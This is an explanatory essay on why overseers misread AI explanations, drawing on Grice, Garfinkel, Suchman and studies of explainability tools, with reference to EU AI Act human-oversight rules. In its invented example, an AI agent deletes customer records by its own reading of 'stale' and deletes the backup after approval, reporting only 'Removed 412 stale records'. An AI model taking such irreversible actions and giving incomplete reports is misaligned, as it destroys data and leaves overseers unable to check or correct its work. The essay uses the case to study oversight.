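# How overseers misread AI explanations, and how to measure and reduce it

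## What an explanation means depends on what its reader already knows

Many AI systems that score, sort or recommend come with explanations of why the system produced a particular output. People act on these explanations, and sometimes they draw conclusions that the explanations do not support. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application and the applicant receives a list of the inputs that mattered. His income has a negative score, which means it counted against him, so he concludes that a higher income would get him the loan. But the score measures only how far his present income pulled this prediction down compared with some reference point, such as the average applicant. It does not measure how the prediction would change if his income rose. That change could be close to zero, or even negative, over the range of incomes he can reach. The score was correct, but he inferred that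 he should raise his income because a loan officer who told him it had counted against him would have meant that.

The same mistake matters more when the reader is an *overseer*, a person responsible for checking, approving or correcting what an AI system does, such as the credit officer who signs off the bank's refusals or the engineer who reviews an AI agent's work before letting it change a live database. An overseer's *reading* of an explanation is what she takes it to show about the model, and a *misreading* is a reading that the explanation does not support. An explanation's *scope* is the set of conclusions it can support, and the applicant drew an *out-of-scope inference*, a conclusion outside that set. A misreading can turn out to be true by luck. If the applicant doubled his income and got the loan, his inference would still be a misreading, because a model in which the increase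 changed nothing could have given his income the same score.

Explanations differ in form and scope. The applicant's list is an example of *local feature importance*, which scores how much each input pushed one prediction up or down. A *counterfactual explanation* gives input changes that would have led to a different output, for instance that the model would have approved a loan a fifth smaller. An *ICE curve* (individual conditional expectation) plots how the prediction for one case changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. A curve for income would have answered the applicant's real question. An explanation can also be a written reason, such as a sentence in the refusal letter. Language models also produce *reasoning text*, or chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer.

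Any of these can go wrong before a reader sees it. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what caused the model's output. If the bank's letter cites income when the applicant's postcode drove the result, the letter is unfaithful, and a careful reader who understands it correctly will be misled. The applicant's scores, however, may be faithful. Better methods of computing them would not correct his mistake, which came from interpreting the list in light of what he already believed about banks. A developer who has verified that an explanation is faithful does not yet know how people read it.

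### The part that nobody states

Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists studied this problem in human conversation long before it came up in AI. Much of their work shares a view called *situated meaning*: what words or actions mean depends on the circumstances in which people use them. Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* applied this view to machines by observing people struggling with a photocopier. On this view, a feature-importance score still has the same mathematical definition for everyone, but the conclusion a person draws from it depends on circumstances such as whose letterhead it appears on and whether it follows a refusal.

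The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people reach such conclusions. Davies (2000) illustrates his account with two people in a kitchen. One asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other replies that he is going to the supermarket in five minutes. The reply does not mention milk, but any competent English speaker infers that there is none left and that some will arrive soon. Grice argued that people expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires, which he called the cooperative principle. The hearer therefore interprets the reply in a way that makes it cooperative.

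Grice called these unstated conclusions implicatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes them as things a hearer can work out from how a speaker said something rather than from what he said, and adds that people do this all the time, mostly without being aware of it. This lack of awareness makes overseers harder to study, because a reader who does not notice an inference cannot report it and will tend to describe her conclusion as something the explanation showed.

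The course handout *Grice's System* sets out the hearer's reasoning step by step. The speaker has said *p*. There is no reason to think that he has stopped cooperating. He could not be cooperating in saying *p* unless he thought *q*. He knows that I can work this out, and he has done nothing to stop me, so he means me to think *q*. For the loan applicant, *p* is the negative score beside his income and *q* is that raising his income would help. The bank knows he wants a loan, and a cooperative bank would hardly single out his income unless income were the thing to change.

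The argument needs a speaker who has thoughts about this particular hearer. The software that computed the score applied one formula to every input in the file, and it would print the same numbers for an engineer looking for a bug or an auditor looking for discrimination. A human designer chose to send the list to applicants, and a good designer anticipates questions, so to some extent there is a cooperative speaker. But she chose a type of display, perhaps years earlier and perhaps to satisfy a lawyer, and nobody looked at this man's file and picked out income for his benefit.

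Grice divided cooperation into four groups of maxims. Each of them licenses a conclusion about an explanation, and each conclusion can fail.

| Maxim | What the reader assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more | Anything missing from the list did not matter | The software shows the top five inputs however large the sixth is |
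| Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for | The stated reason has grounds behind it | A language model can write a plausible reason that had no part in its output |
| Relation: be relevant | The items bear on what the reader wants to do | The software computes the same items for every reader and purpose |
| Manner: be clear, brief and orderly | Words have their usual sense, and the order means something | The "income" column holds a figure from two years ago, and the order is alphabetical |

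Human speakers also have trouble with the maxims because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the maxims often conflict. A speaker may have to choose between giving less information than the hearer wants and making a claim on weak evidence. In conversation, the speaker can hedge, and the hearer notices. But when a list stops at five items, the reader can't tell from the list why it stopped.

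A longer list is not a safe remedy either, because readers also draw inferences from what an explanation includes. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) use the same maxims to warn that explaining something a person already understands can suggest to her that she may not understand it. A credit officer who finds three paragraphs on how the model treats missing payslips may reasonably wonder what is unusual about the payslips in front of her.

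### Advice from a table of random numbers

A reader can supply much more than one step. In an experiment that the sociologist Garfinkel (1959) described in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures*, students supplied practically everything. He told ten undergraduates that a psychiatry department was exploring new ways of advising people on personal problems. Each student described one of his own to an experimenter posing as a trainee counsellor, then asked him at least ten yes-or-no questions over an intercom. After every answer, the student pulled out a wall plug so that the counsellor could not hear, and recorded his thoughts on tape. Garfinkel had fixed the answers beforehand with a table of random numbers, and every student who asked the same number of questions got the same series.

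One of the students was Jewish and was dating a girl who was not, which seemed to make his father uncomfortable. He asked whether he should keep seeing her, and the counsellor answered "no". He asked whether he should discuss it further with his father, and the answer was "yes". He then asked whether he should still date her if his father said to carry on but seemed not to mean it. The answer was "yes" again, which surprised him, and he supposed that the counsellor did not quite know what his father was like. At the end he said that the answers had a lot of meaning for him and were perhaps what he would have expected from someone who fully understood the situation.

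A second student was struggling with a physics degree. The first nine answers in his transcript are the same as the first student's, in the same order, and they worked just as well as guidance on physics. Some of the answers he received also contradicted each other. The counsellor answered "yes" when he asked whether he could improve his study habits, and "no" five questions later when he asked nearly the same thing. The student accepted the later answer. He came away believing that he would never get a degree and should leave university, but would still receive an Air Force commission, which he had said required a degree.

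All ten students completed the exchange without difficulty. Garfinkel found that they heard each reply as a response to what they had just asked, and when a reply fitted badly, they sometimes changed their view of what they had asked. They waited for later answers to clarify earlier ones. They took contradictions to mean that the adviser had learned more in the meantime or had changed his mind. Very often, students attributed their own words to the adviser. The physics student asked whether he should study at school every evening, heard "no", and reported, "He says I shouldn't come to school and study." All of the students were surprised afterwards at how much of the advice they had contributed.

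Some students did suspect a trick, but their suspicions faded when the answers made sense, and were least likely to last when the answers agreed with what the student already thought. This suggests that an overseer will be slowest to question an explanation that matches her own view of the case. Even the suspicious students had trouble with the idea that the answers were random. They took the answers as evidence of deceit, so they still assumed an intention behind them.

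Garfinkel named the process the documentary method of interpretation, after the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A person treats each thing he hears as a "document" of some underlying pattern, then uses the pattern to interpret the next thing he hears. The students drew the pattern from what they took to be common knowledge about families, universities and jobs, and they presumed that the adviser knew it too. Garfinkel drew here on the philosopher Alfred Schutz, who held that in daily life each of us assumes that another person in our position would see roughly what we see. A credit officer makes the same assumption when she reads that "short employment history" counted against an applicant. She would allow for two years spent caring for a parent, and may suppose that the model has done so too, although it received only a number of months.

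Garfinkel's experiment involved ten students and had no comparison group. He gave no counts behind phrases like "very common", and he said that he designed the experiment to exaggerate the process he wanted to examine. The students also had good reason to trust the answers, because he had told them that the answers came from a counsellor. The experiment therefore shows that people can easily build coherent advice out of random answers, but it doesn't show how often overseers misread real explanations. Real explanations, unlike the random answers, carry information, which probably makes the reader's additions harder to detect, because part of what she concludes is right. Still, students who had received no advice reported that the advice made sense, so an overseer's statement that an explanation made sense to her is weak evidence that she read it correctly.

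### How people normally catch a misunderstanding

Conversation still mostly works, partly because people check that they understand each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compare conversation to a piano duet, in which both players must play the same piece and keep adjusting to each other's tempo and loudness. They cannot begin without a great deal of *common ground*, the things that both know and take each other to know, and can therefore leave unsaid. Clark and Brennan stress that partners must also update this common ground moment by moment.

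*Grounding* is what two parties do during an exchange to establish that they have understood each other. According to the online notes Garden Patch, which summarise the chapter, every contribution to a conversation has two phases. The speaker presents something, and the other person gives evidence of having understood it, perhaps by nodding, paraphrasing, or taking a next turn that makes sense. Until then, the contribution is incomplete. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of two people, Don and Michael, arranging by email to meet at a restaurant. If Michael does not reply, Don may telephone. They stop checking when both believe they understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand, so how much checking is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. One reply may be enough to arrange a lunch, but refusing someone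 a mortgage on the strength of an explanation should require more checking.

Most explanations of AI outputs have only the first phase. The software presents a list of scores and the reader forms a view, but the system does not register what that view is. Garden Patch lists eight properties of a medium that affect grounding, including whether the parties can see and hear each other, whether they take turns, and whether they can look back at earlier messages. A printed list does let the applicant look back, but rereading won't help him much, because he brings the same assumption to it every time. In Garfinkel's experiment, the students spoke their interpretations aloud only after unplugging the intercom, so the adviser could not object that he hadn't meant that. Someone reading an explanation on a screen is always in the students' position, with no one to correct their interpretation.

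Common ground also has to be mutual, but when a model produces the explanation, the assumptions may be only the reader's. The applicant assumes that a bank will mention things he can change, and that the bank knows he assumes this, but no such knowledge about him went into computing the score. Research on teamwork treats this gap as something people have to manage continuously. According to work by Klein and others, summarised by Mueller and colleagues, team members remind and update one another, watch for signs that a shared understanding has broken down, and repair it when it has. Klein and others extended these requirements to machines in the team, which should signal their status and intentions and take account of the signals of others. A static explanation meets hardly any of these requirements, so whoever deploys it has to find out some other way what its readers conclude.

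### Why overseers have to get it right

An applicant who misreads a score mostly wastes his own effort, but an overseer's misreading affects other people. She may approve an output she should have stopped, overrule a sound one, or send engineers to fix an input that was not at fault. She is also likely to repeat the error in every similar case.

European law will soon require providers of some AI systems to enable overseers to interpret the output correctly. The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, policing and credit. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. One is "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output". The article mentions interpretation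 tools as one thing to consider in doing this. The others are to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it, to stay aware of *automation bias* (the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output), to disregard or override an output, and to halt the system.

Article 14 requires that overseers be enabled to interpret the output correctly, and explanations are only tools for doing so. An explanation that leads competent people to misread the output therefore works against the provision, however faithful it is. The article does not promise that every overseer will interpret every output correctly, and it prescribes no test of whether they do. Still, it is hard to see how a provider could show that people are able to interpret an output without asking a few of them to interpret one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*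 (2025) points out that Article 14 is aimed especially at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, on matters such as data governance, transparency and accuracy. Few safeguards are therefore left to catch an overseer's misreading.

The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the sections that contain Article 14. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these sections will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which Annex I lists. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. National Law Review names credit assessment among the Annex III uses, so a bank's model like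 the one above would fall under the December 2027 date. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The concern reaches well beyond credit scoring. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that making AI systems behave as people want depends on human judgement at every stage. People curate the training data and supply the preferences from which models learn, and later they audit the systems and supervise them at work. Yet researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of those judgements. The paper names five bottlenecks that researchers should work on:

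- people's judgements are biased and shift with the context
- people hold different values and dispute them
- a supervisor can attend to only so much, and get through only so much
- people have a limited ability to reason about what would have happened under other conditions (counterfactual reasoning)
- a supervisor's own expertise limits what she can verify

Misread explanations involve at least three of the five items in this list, though none is specifically about them. One is judgement that shifts with context, since a reader's circumstances can change how she reads an explanation. Another is counterfactual reasoning, where the applicant went wrong by taking a score for his actual income as an answer about an income he did not have. A third is the limit that expertise sets on verification, where the overseer cannot check the output herself. This limit is likely to matter more as systems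 take on work beyond unaided human expertise. A credit officer who doubts an explanation can still open the file and form her own view of the loan, but an overseer of a system that works beyond her competence may have little except the explanation to go on, and nothing else to show her that she has misread it.

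## Recording a session to find where the misreading starts

Overseers seldom notice the inferences they add to an explanation, so interviewing them afterwards will mostly repeat the misreading. An investigator needs to watch an overseer use a real explanation on a real case, and record both what the overseer took it to mean and what the system had done. Suchman developed a way to make such a record in her 1985 thesis on photocopier use.

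### Filming people at a photocopier

Customers had complained to Xerox that one of its large copiers was "too complicated", although the advertisement promised that they only had to press a green button. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman recalls persuading her colleagues at the company's Palo Alto research centre to install one and invite their co-workers to try it. The people videotaped struggling with it were scientists and engineers, so she concluded that the trouble came from their unfamiliarity with this machine, not from a general lack of technical skill.

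She had earlier spent about 20 hours in offices, watching new users of the copier and taking notes with pencil and paper. The users were visibly confused, but she was confused too, and she decided she could not understand their trouble without a recording.

Meanwhile, her colleagues built a computer-based help system for the copier. A user answered questions about her document and the copies she wanted, and the program displayed instructions one screen at a time. Each screen ended with an instruction to do something the machine's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover. The designers assumed that a user who had done this had understood the whole screen. The program kept no history of the user's actions. After each detectable change, it checked the machine's current state, found the first unfinished step, and displayed the instructions for it.

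For the thesis, Suchman filmed people using this help system for the first time. She chose tasks that had given new users trouble before and let people work through them without stepping in. Some worked in pairs, which she encouraged. Two people sharing a simple job have to tell each other what they think is going on, so they explain their thinking without being asked.

She laid out the transcripts in four columns. The first listed the user's actions that the machine could not detect, and the second listed those it could. The third showed what the user could see of the machine's behavior, and the fourth gave the design rationale behind it. The middle two columns therefore held everything that passed between person and machine, while the outer two held what each action meant to the user and to the designers.

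### A loop and a garden path

One pair wanted to copy a bound document. They had to open a section of the copier called the Bound Document Aid, put the document on the glass, and slide the document cover, a smaller part inside the Aid, over the document. Their condensed transcript shows how they went wrong.

| Users: not detectable | Users: detectable | Machine: visible to users | Machine: design rationale |
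|---|---|---|---|
| | | Screen 3: slide the document cover left until it latches | This is the next step for a bound document |
| They look for the cover, tug at a belt, and settle on the whole Aid | | Further text on screen 3: the cover is an eyeshield | Users may wonder why they should close it |
| | They close the Aid | Screen 2: pull the latch and open the Aid | The Aid must be open, and it is closed |
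| They reread screen 2, agree that they have done it all, and wait for the machine to start | | No change | The program responds only to a detectable action |

The designers had expected users to ask why they should close the cover, but this pair needed to know which part the cover was. When nothing happened, they decided they must still have something to do. One of them read that opening the Aid let the user place a document on the glass, and inferred that theirs was badly placed. The copier could not detect that. Much later, one of them noticed the word "slide" in the instruction and found the right cover.

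Several pairs fell into this loop, and some did not notice at first that they had gone backwards. Suchman attributes this to what people expect from conversation. They normally take a new instruction to mean that their last action was correct, and a speaker who has been misunderstood usually rephrases instead of repeating the same words. Users therefore took the return of an old screen as progress. One woman remarked that she hadn't slid anything to the left ("I just banged it down") and carried on.

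In another session, the users didn't notice their mistake and the machine didn't detect it. Two people wanted four copies of a multi-page document. The instruction was to load all the pages at once, but they apparently didn't read it, and older copiers had taken one page at a time. One user loaded page one. The sensors detected a document, the program displayed the start button, and the machine made four copies of that page. "So it made four of the first?" she asked, and looked at the screen, where a message confirmed the copies had been made. The message was true of the single page in the machine, but it also fit her belief that she should now load the next one.

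The user took out page one and put in page two. The program treated the job as unfinished until the tray was empty, so it displayed an instruction to remove the original. She replied that she had done so, meaning page one. The session then stalled, with each waiting for the other.

Suchman calls this a garden path. The machine's sensors registered the user's error as a correct action, so it responded as if she had done the right thing, and by the time she ran into trouble the cause was several steps back. An overseer is in the same position when she approves an agent's work based on a misunderstanding and the agent goes on to the next task.

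Suchman also describes the opposite case, a false alarm. Two people wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document, and the machine first had to make one unbound master. When that single copy came out, they concluded that something had failed. An overseer would make the same mistake by overruling a sound output because they mistook an intermediate result for a wrong final one.

### Why a plan does not settle what happened

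The help system was based on the theory, common in artificial intelligence research at the time, that people act by carrying out plans. If that were right, a program that had the user's plan could correctly interpret each of her actions. Suchman argues against this theory with a comparison from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with an objective and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his objective at any moment but cannot describe his course.

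She claims that all purposeful action, even planned action, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. A plan has to be vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances, and an account given afterwards leaves out the adjustments that made the plan work. So people use a plan as one resource, along with whatever they find around them, but it does not determine what they do. The copier's program followed its plan, but its users had to use the instructions and the machine in front of them to work out what the plan required.

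She illustrates the point with a story from the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down everything he takes. The two lists end up identical, but neither records how he found things or chose between brands. An AI agent's report of finished work is much like the detective's list. If the agent writes the report by ticking off each item on its to-do list, the overseer learns how each item came out, but has to fill in for herself what the agent had to decide along the way.

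### Recording an overseer

The four columns work for an overseer and an AI system, but the recording should start before the explanation appears and continue until after the overseer has made her decision. It should capture her screen and voice, any other window or document she consults, and the system's logs, all timed by the same clock. The investigator should also save the exact text or chart the overseer saw, since the system may produce a different one next time.

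Recording overseers in pairs is useful here too, but Suchman points out that people who work together also organise what they do around the collaboration. If overseers normally work alone, the investigator should record some of them alone and accept that the first column will contain less.

The first column records what the overseer says, looks up or hesitates over, as long as the system doesn't receive it. The second records what the system does receive, such as clicks, approvals and typed messages. The third records exactly what appeared on her screen.

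The fourth column is harder to fill than it was for Suchman, because people had written the copier's rules and could say what each screen was for. Nobody writes such a rationale for each output of a language model, so the investigator has to use other evidence: the commands the agent ran, the instructions and data it received, and the documentation of how the software computes its explanations. If this evidence does not show why the system did something, the entry should be "unknown". The entry should never come from the agent's own account, because that account is what the investigator is checking. It also helps if the person filling in this column has not read the first, so that the overseer's interpretation does not influence the entry.

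The investigator then reads the record from the top and asks at each row what the overseer must believe for her words and actions to make sense. The first row where the fourth column does not support that belief is the first point of divergence. He should also mark the first row where anyone could have seen a problem, because between the two rows the overseer is acting on a misunderstanding that nobody has noticed. In the garden path, the user diverged when she loaded a single page, but the problem became visible only when she asked about "four of the first", after the machine had printed.

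### An invented example

Ana and Ben are imaginary overseers of an AI agent that maintains a company's customer database. Their team calls a record "stale" when it is an old copy that a newer record has replaced, so deleting it loses nothing, but nobody has told the agent what the team means by the word.

| Row | Overseers: not received by the agent | Overseers: received by the agent | Agent: visible to overseers | Agent: logs and inputs |
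|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | A request to clean up the customer table before a move to new software | | The request does not define what to remove |
| 2 | | | "Removed 412 stale records. Ready to move." | The agent deleted every record unchanged for 18 months |
| 3 | Ana is pleased that the old copies have gone. Ben thinks 412 is a lot, and Ana reminds him that an import in the spring created duplicates | | | |
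| 4 | Ben checks that the table is 412 rows shorter | | | |
| 5 | | They approve the move | "Move complete." | On approval, the agent deletes the backup |

The first divergence is in row 3, where Ana refers to old copies. The log in row 2 shows that the agent instead deleted customers who had not changed their details. Ben's doubt might have exposed the mistake, but Ana found a reason for the number, much as Garfinkel's students did for random answers. Ben's check in row 4 could not have helped, because the table would be 412 rows shorter under either meaning of "stale". Opening a few of the deleted records would have shown which meaning the agent used. Since nobody did, the mistake may go unnoticed until one of those customers calls and has no account.

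### Sorting what the record shows

After finding the divergence, the investigator needs to identify the kind of problem, because each kind requires a different fix. The questions below work best in order.

| Finding | Question to ask of the record | How it would look in Ana and Ben's case |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful explanation | Does the explanation conflict with the evidence of what produced the output? | The agent deleted records that the new software could not import, and reported them as stale |
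| Word used differently | Do the overseer and the system apply the same word to different things? | The agent meant old records, and Ana understood replaced ones |
| Missing social or organisational context | Did the overseer's conclusion depend on a fact about the workplace that she or the system lacked? | Both mean replaced records, but a legal dispute requires the company to keep some of them, and Ana assumes that the agent has done so |
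| Out-of-scope inference | Would the explanation still fail to support her conclusion if it were faithful, the words were shared and everyone knew the relevant facts? | Ana concludes that no stale records remain, though the report covers only those the agent removed |

Strictly speaking, a reader misled by a word or a missing fact has also drawn a conclusion that the explanation doesn't support. In the key, "out-of-scope inference" covers only cases where this type of explanation could not support the conclusion in any workplace. A general warning about the explanation might prevent those errors, but Ana needed someone to tell her what this agent meant by "stale".

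*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) offers a simpler division into system-specific failures, caused by technical limitations, and user-specific failures, caused by the inferences users make. An unfaithful explanation is a system failure, and an out-of-scope inference is a user failure. The other two findings fit less well. Ana made an inference about "stale", but it was the usual one in her team, and the agent's use of the word was no more wrong than hers. An investigator who classifies this as a user failure may send her for training when changing one word of the report would have been enough.

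The same paper warns that failures can interact and even amplify one another, because the system first produces an explanation and the user then interprets it. One session may therefore need more than one entry from the key. For example, an agent might give a false reason containing a word the overseer misunderstands, and the overseer would still misunderstand that word after the reason was corrected.

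The question about unfaithfulness comes first because careful reading doesn't protect against it. The closest experimental evidence comes from *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), in which 160 people sorted photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. They were split into four equal groups. One group worked unaided, and the other three saw an AI's classification, which was always right. Of those three, one saw no explanation, one saw a correct explanation and one saw an incorrect explanation, with both kinds written by the language model GPT-4o. The incorrect explanations mentioned things visible in the photograph but justified the classification with features of a different style.

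People who saw the AI's advice with correct explanations classified 92.5% of the buildings correctly, against 86.0% for those who saw incorrect explanations. People who saw the advice without an explanation scored 87.9%, not significantly different from the group with incorrect explanations. People without the AI's help scored 60.8%. So incorrect explanations made some people reject or overlook correct advice, even though they could open a correct description of the three styles at any time.

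Spitzer and colleagues were mainly interested in what people had learned once the AI was gone. Their claim that incorrect explanations impaired this learning is stronger than their evidence. In a final test without help, people who had seen incorrect explanations scored 63.3%, against 72.5% for those who had seen correct ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The incorrect-explanation group also did no worse than people who had seen only the classifications. When asked to describe the styles in their own words, they scored significantly lower than the classification-only group, but not significantly lower than either of the other two groups.

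The experiment also did not measure faithfulness, because the researchers judged each explanation against the classification and the facts of architecture, not against what went on inside the model. But it does separate a fault in the text from a fault in the reading. A participant who could repeat an incorrect explanation word for word would have learned the wrong features more thoroughly, and only someone who compared the text with the building could have found the error. In Ana's case, the fault was in the reading. The agent's report was defensible by its own rule, but she misread what it meant.

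### How far a recording can be trusted

Transcribing speech, lining it up with logs and arguing over each row is slow, so most teams will manage only a few sessions. A few sessions can show that a misreading happened and how it developed, but not how often overseers make it. Suchman also chose tasks that had caused trouble and people who were new to the machine, because experienced users no longer visibly work out what it is doing. An investigator who does the same will see misreadings more often than they occur in everyday work, and may miss those that come with habit.

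Another team also can't repeat such a study the way it would repeat a controlled experiment. Suchman describes her own set-up as "a sort of uncontrolled experimentation". She thought a controlled experiment or a fixed coding scheme would be premature, because either would have required her to decide beforehand what mattered about the sessions. Other researchers can, however, watch the same tape and dispute her interpretation, which she saw as the great advantage of video over an observer's notes. Looking back, Suchman adds that she had studied people following instructions in a laboratory-like setting, not using a copier during ordinary work. Recordings of overseers working on staged cases have the same weakness, which is a good reason to record them working on real cases.

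The analyst's background also affects what he finds. Only someone who knows how the copier handles pages would see a misunderstanding in the remark about "four of the first". In the invented example, a colleague from Ana's team would probably pass over her comment about old copies because he uses "stale" as she does, while an engineer who knew only the agent might not realise that the team used the word differently. It therefore helps to have one analyst who knows the overseers' work and another who knows the system. Each should mark the first divergence separately before they compare. If only one of them has marked a row, it may well contain a word or an assumption that the other shares with Ana or with the agent's developers.

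## Choosing test readers: what people bring to an explanation

A few recorded sessions don't include enough readers to measure how common a misreading is. The easiest people to recruit are students, online workers and the developer's own colleagues, but a credit officer may differ from all of them in what she knows about AI, lending and her bank. A test on people unlike her can find misreadings she would never make and miss the ones she does make.

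### Trusting numbers for different reasons

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, compared two groups of young adults in the US. One group was 96 undergraduates taking an AI course, and the other was 83 online workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups had similar ages and levels of education. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves, and only their commentary differed:

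- the first gave reasons in ordinary language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders
- the second stated its action, such as "I will stand still"
- the third displayed five unlabelled numbers

Only the numbers came from the software that chose the moves. It had learned to estimate how much future reward each move would bring, and it always made the move with the highest estimate. The estimates do not show why one move is better than another. The first robot's reasons came from a separate program, which produced what a person might say while making the same moves.

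Participants ranked the robots on five dimensions: how understandable each robot's explanations were, how confident they were that it could do its task, how intelligent it was, how friendly it was, and how willing they were to give it a second chance after it failed. They also wrote a reason for each ranking.

On all five dimensions, the AI students preferred the robot that gave reasons. Friendliness was the only dimension on which the other group clearly preferred it to the robot that stated its actions. Both groups found the numbers harder to understand than plain statements of action. Even so, the students ranked the robot that gave numbers as more intelligent than the one that stated its actions, while the other group showed no preference among the three robots on intelligence.

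According to Ehsan and colleagues, both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, but their written answers gave different reasons. The students saw mathematics and assumed a sound method behind it. A few worked out that the robot picked the highest number, but others trusted the numbers without understanding them. Many also thought they could use the numbers to debug the robot, although the numbers contained little information about why it failed. Some people without AI training were impressed because they could not understand the numbers. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

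These two mistakes need different corrections. The students needed to know that the numbers were of little use for diagnosis, while the others needed to know that output they couldn't understand might be worthless. Researchers could not have distinguished the two mistakes by asking only how much people trusted each robot.

The researchers could not randomly assign people an AI education, and the university students in the study probably differed from the online workers in other ways too. The researchers also asked for participants' impressions of the robots but did not check what participants had concluded about how the robots worked. The results therefore show that background is associated with what people value in an explanation, but they do not show which group misread the explanations more often.

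### Experts who explained the fault away

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) give reason to doubt that appointing overseers who know AI well is enough to avoid the problem. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into an exercise for eleven others at a large technology company. The exercise used 1994 US census records and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

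Each participant received a printed tutorial and one of two tools for understanding the model. Six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a chart can show each input's effect. Five used SHAP, which calculates local feature importance by dividing the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

In one problem, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the higher earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made predicted income jump at 38. Only four of the eleven participants questioned this. Another noticed the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant objected to a dataset that listed federal employees under three different names. On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion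 or suspicion. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Several participants trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular. One did not fully understand what the SHAP values were, but supposed that the tool showed them for a reason. This participant was applying Grice's assumption of a cooperative speaker to the tool, despite having the training to question it.

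Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. They randomly assigned each person one of the tools, with either its real charts or manipulated ones. In the manipulated charts, they had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared to be the most important. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion about the model or the data, nor significantly less likely to think the model was ready for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of people rated its readiness above neutral.

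People who used GAMs read the charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and were more confident that they understood them. Few people using either tool could accurately describe what the charts showed.

The participants worked with unfamiliar data after a short tutorial, and might have noticed more in their own data. The study also had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show that training is useless, and the more experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model with nonsensical explanations. But the study does show that AI expertise doesn't remove the problem, and that an expert's confidence in her own reading is poor evidence that it is right.

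### Comparing the explanation with one's own

To decide which differences between readers matter, an investigator needs some idea of how readers interpret an explanation. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose an unusually exact account of how people read saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a model's classification. In their theory, people start by expecting the AI to decide as they would. When they see its map, they compare it with the maps they would draw for each possible answer, and shift their expectation towards the answer whose map matches it more closely.

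The theory expresses this as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the picture, *c* is a possible label and *e* is the AI's map. The term *P(c | x)* is how likely the reader thinks it is, before seeing the map, that the AI chose label *c*. The left-hand side is how likely she thinks it afterwards. The sum runs over all the labels she is considering. The remaining term, *p(e | c, x)*, measures how well the map fits label *c* in her eyes:

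$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\left[-\lambda\,(1 - s_c)\right]$$

In the second formula, *s<sub>c</sub>* is the similarity between the AI's map and the one people would draw for label *c*, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. The number λ sets how quickly the fit falls as the maps become less similar. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on how people generalise from one thing to similar things.

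Suppose a picture contains a toaster and a quill, and a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI labelled it "toaster" and a 30% chance that it chose "quill". The AI's map has a similarity of 0.3 to the map she would draw for the toaster and 0.8 to the one she would draw for the quill. If λ is 4, the map fits "quill" about 7.4 times as well, because exp(4 × (0.8 − 0.3)) is about 7.4. Multiplying her odds of 3 to 7 for "quill" by 7.4 gives about 3.2 to 1, so she now thinks there is a 76% chance that the AI chose "quill". A second reader who would have drawn different maps could reach the opposite conclusion from the same explanation.

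Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 pictures and an image classifier that had labelled 30 of them correctly. For each picture, participants chose which of two labels the AI had given. One group of 41 saw only the pictures, and their choices provided the starting beliefs. Another group of 46 also saw the AI's maps. Separate groups of 65 and 72 people marked the regions they thought mattered for each label, and the researchers averaged these drawings to calculate the similarities.

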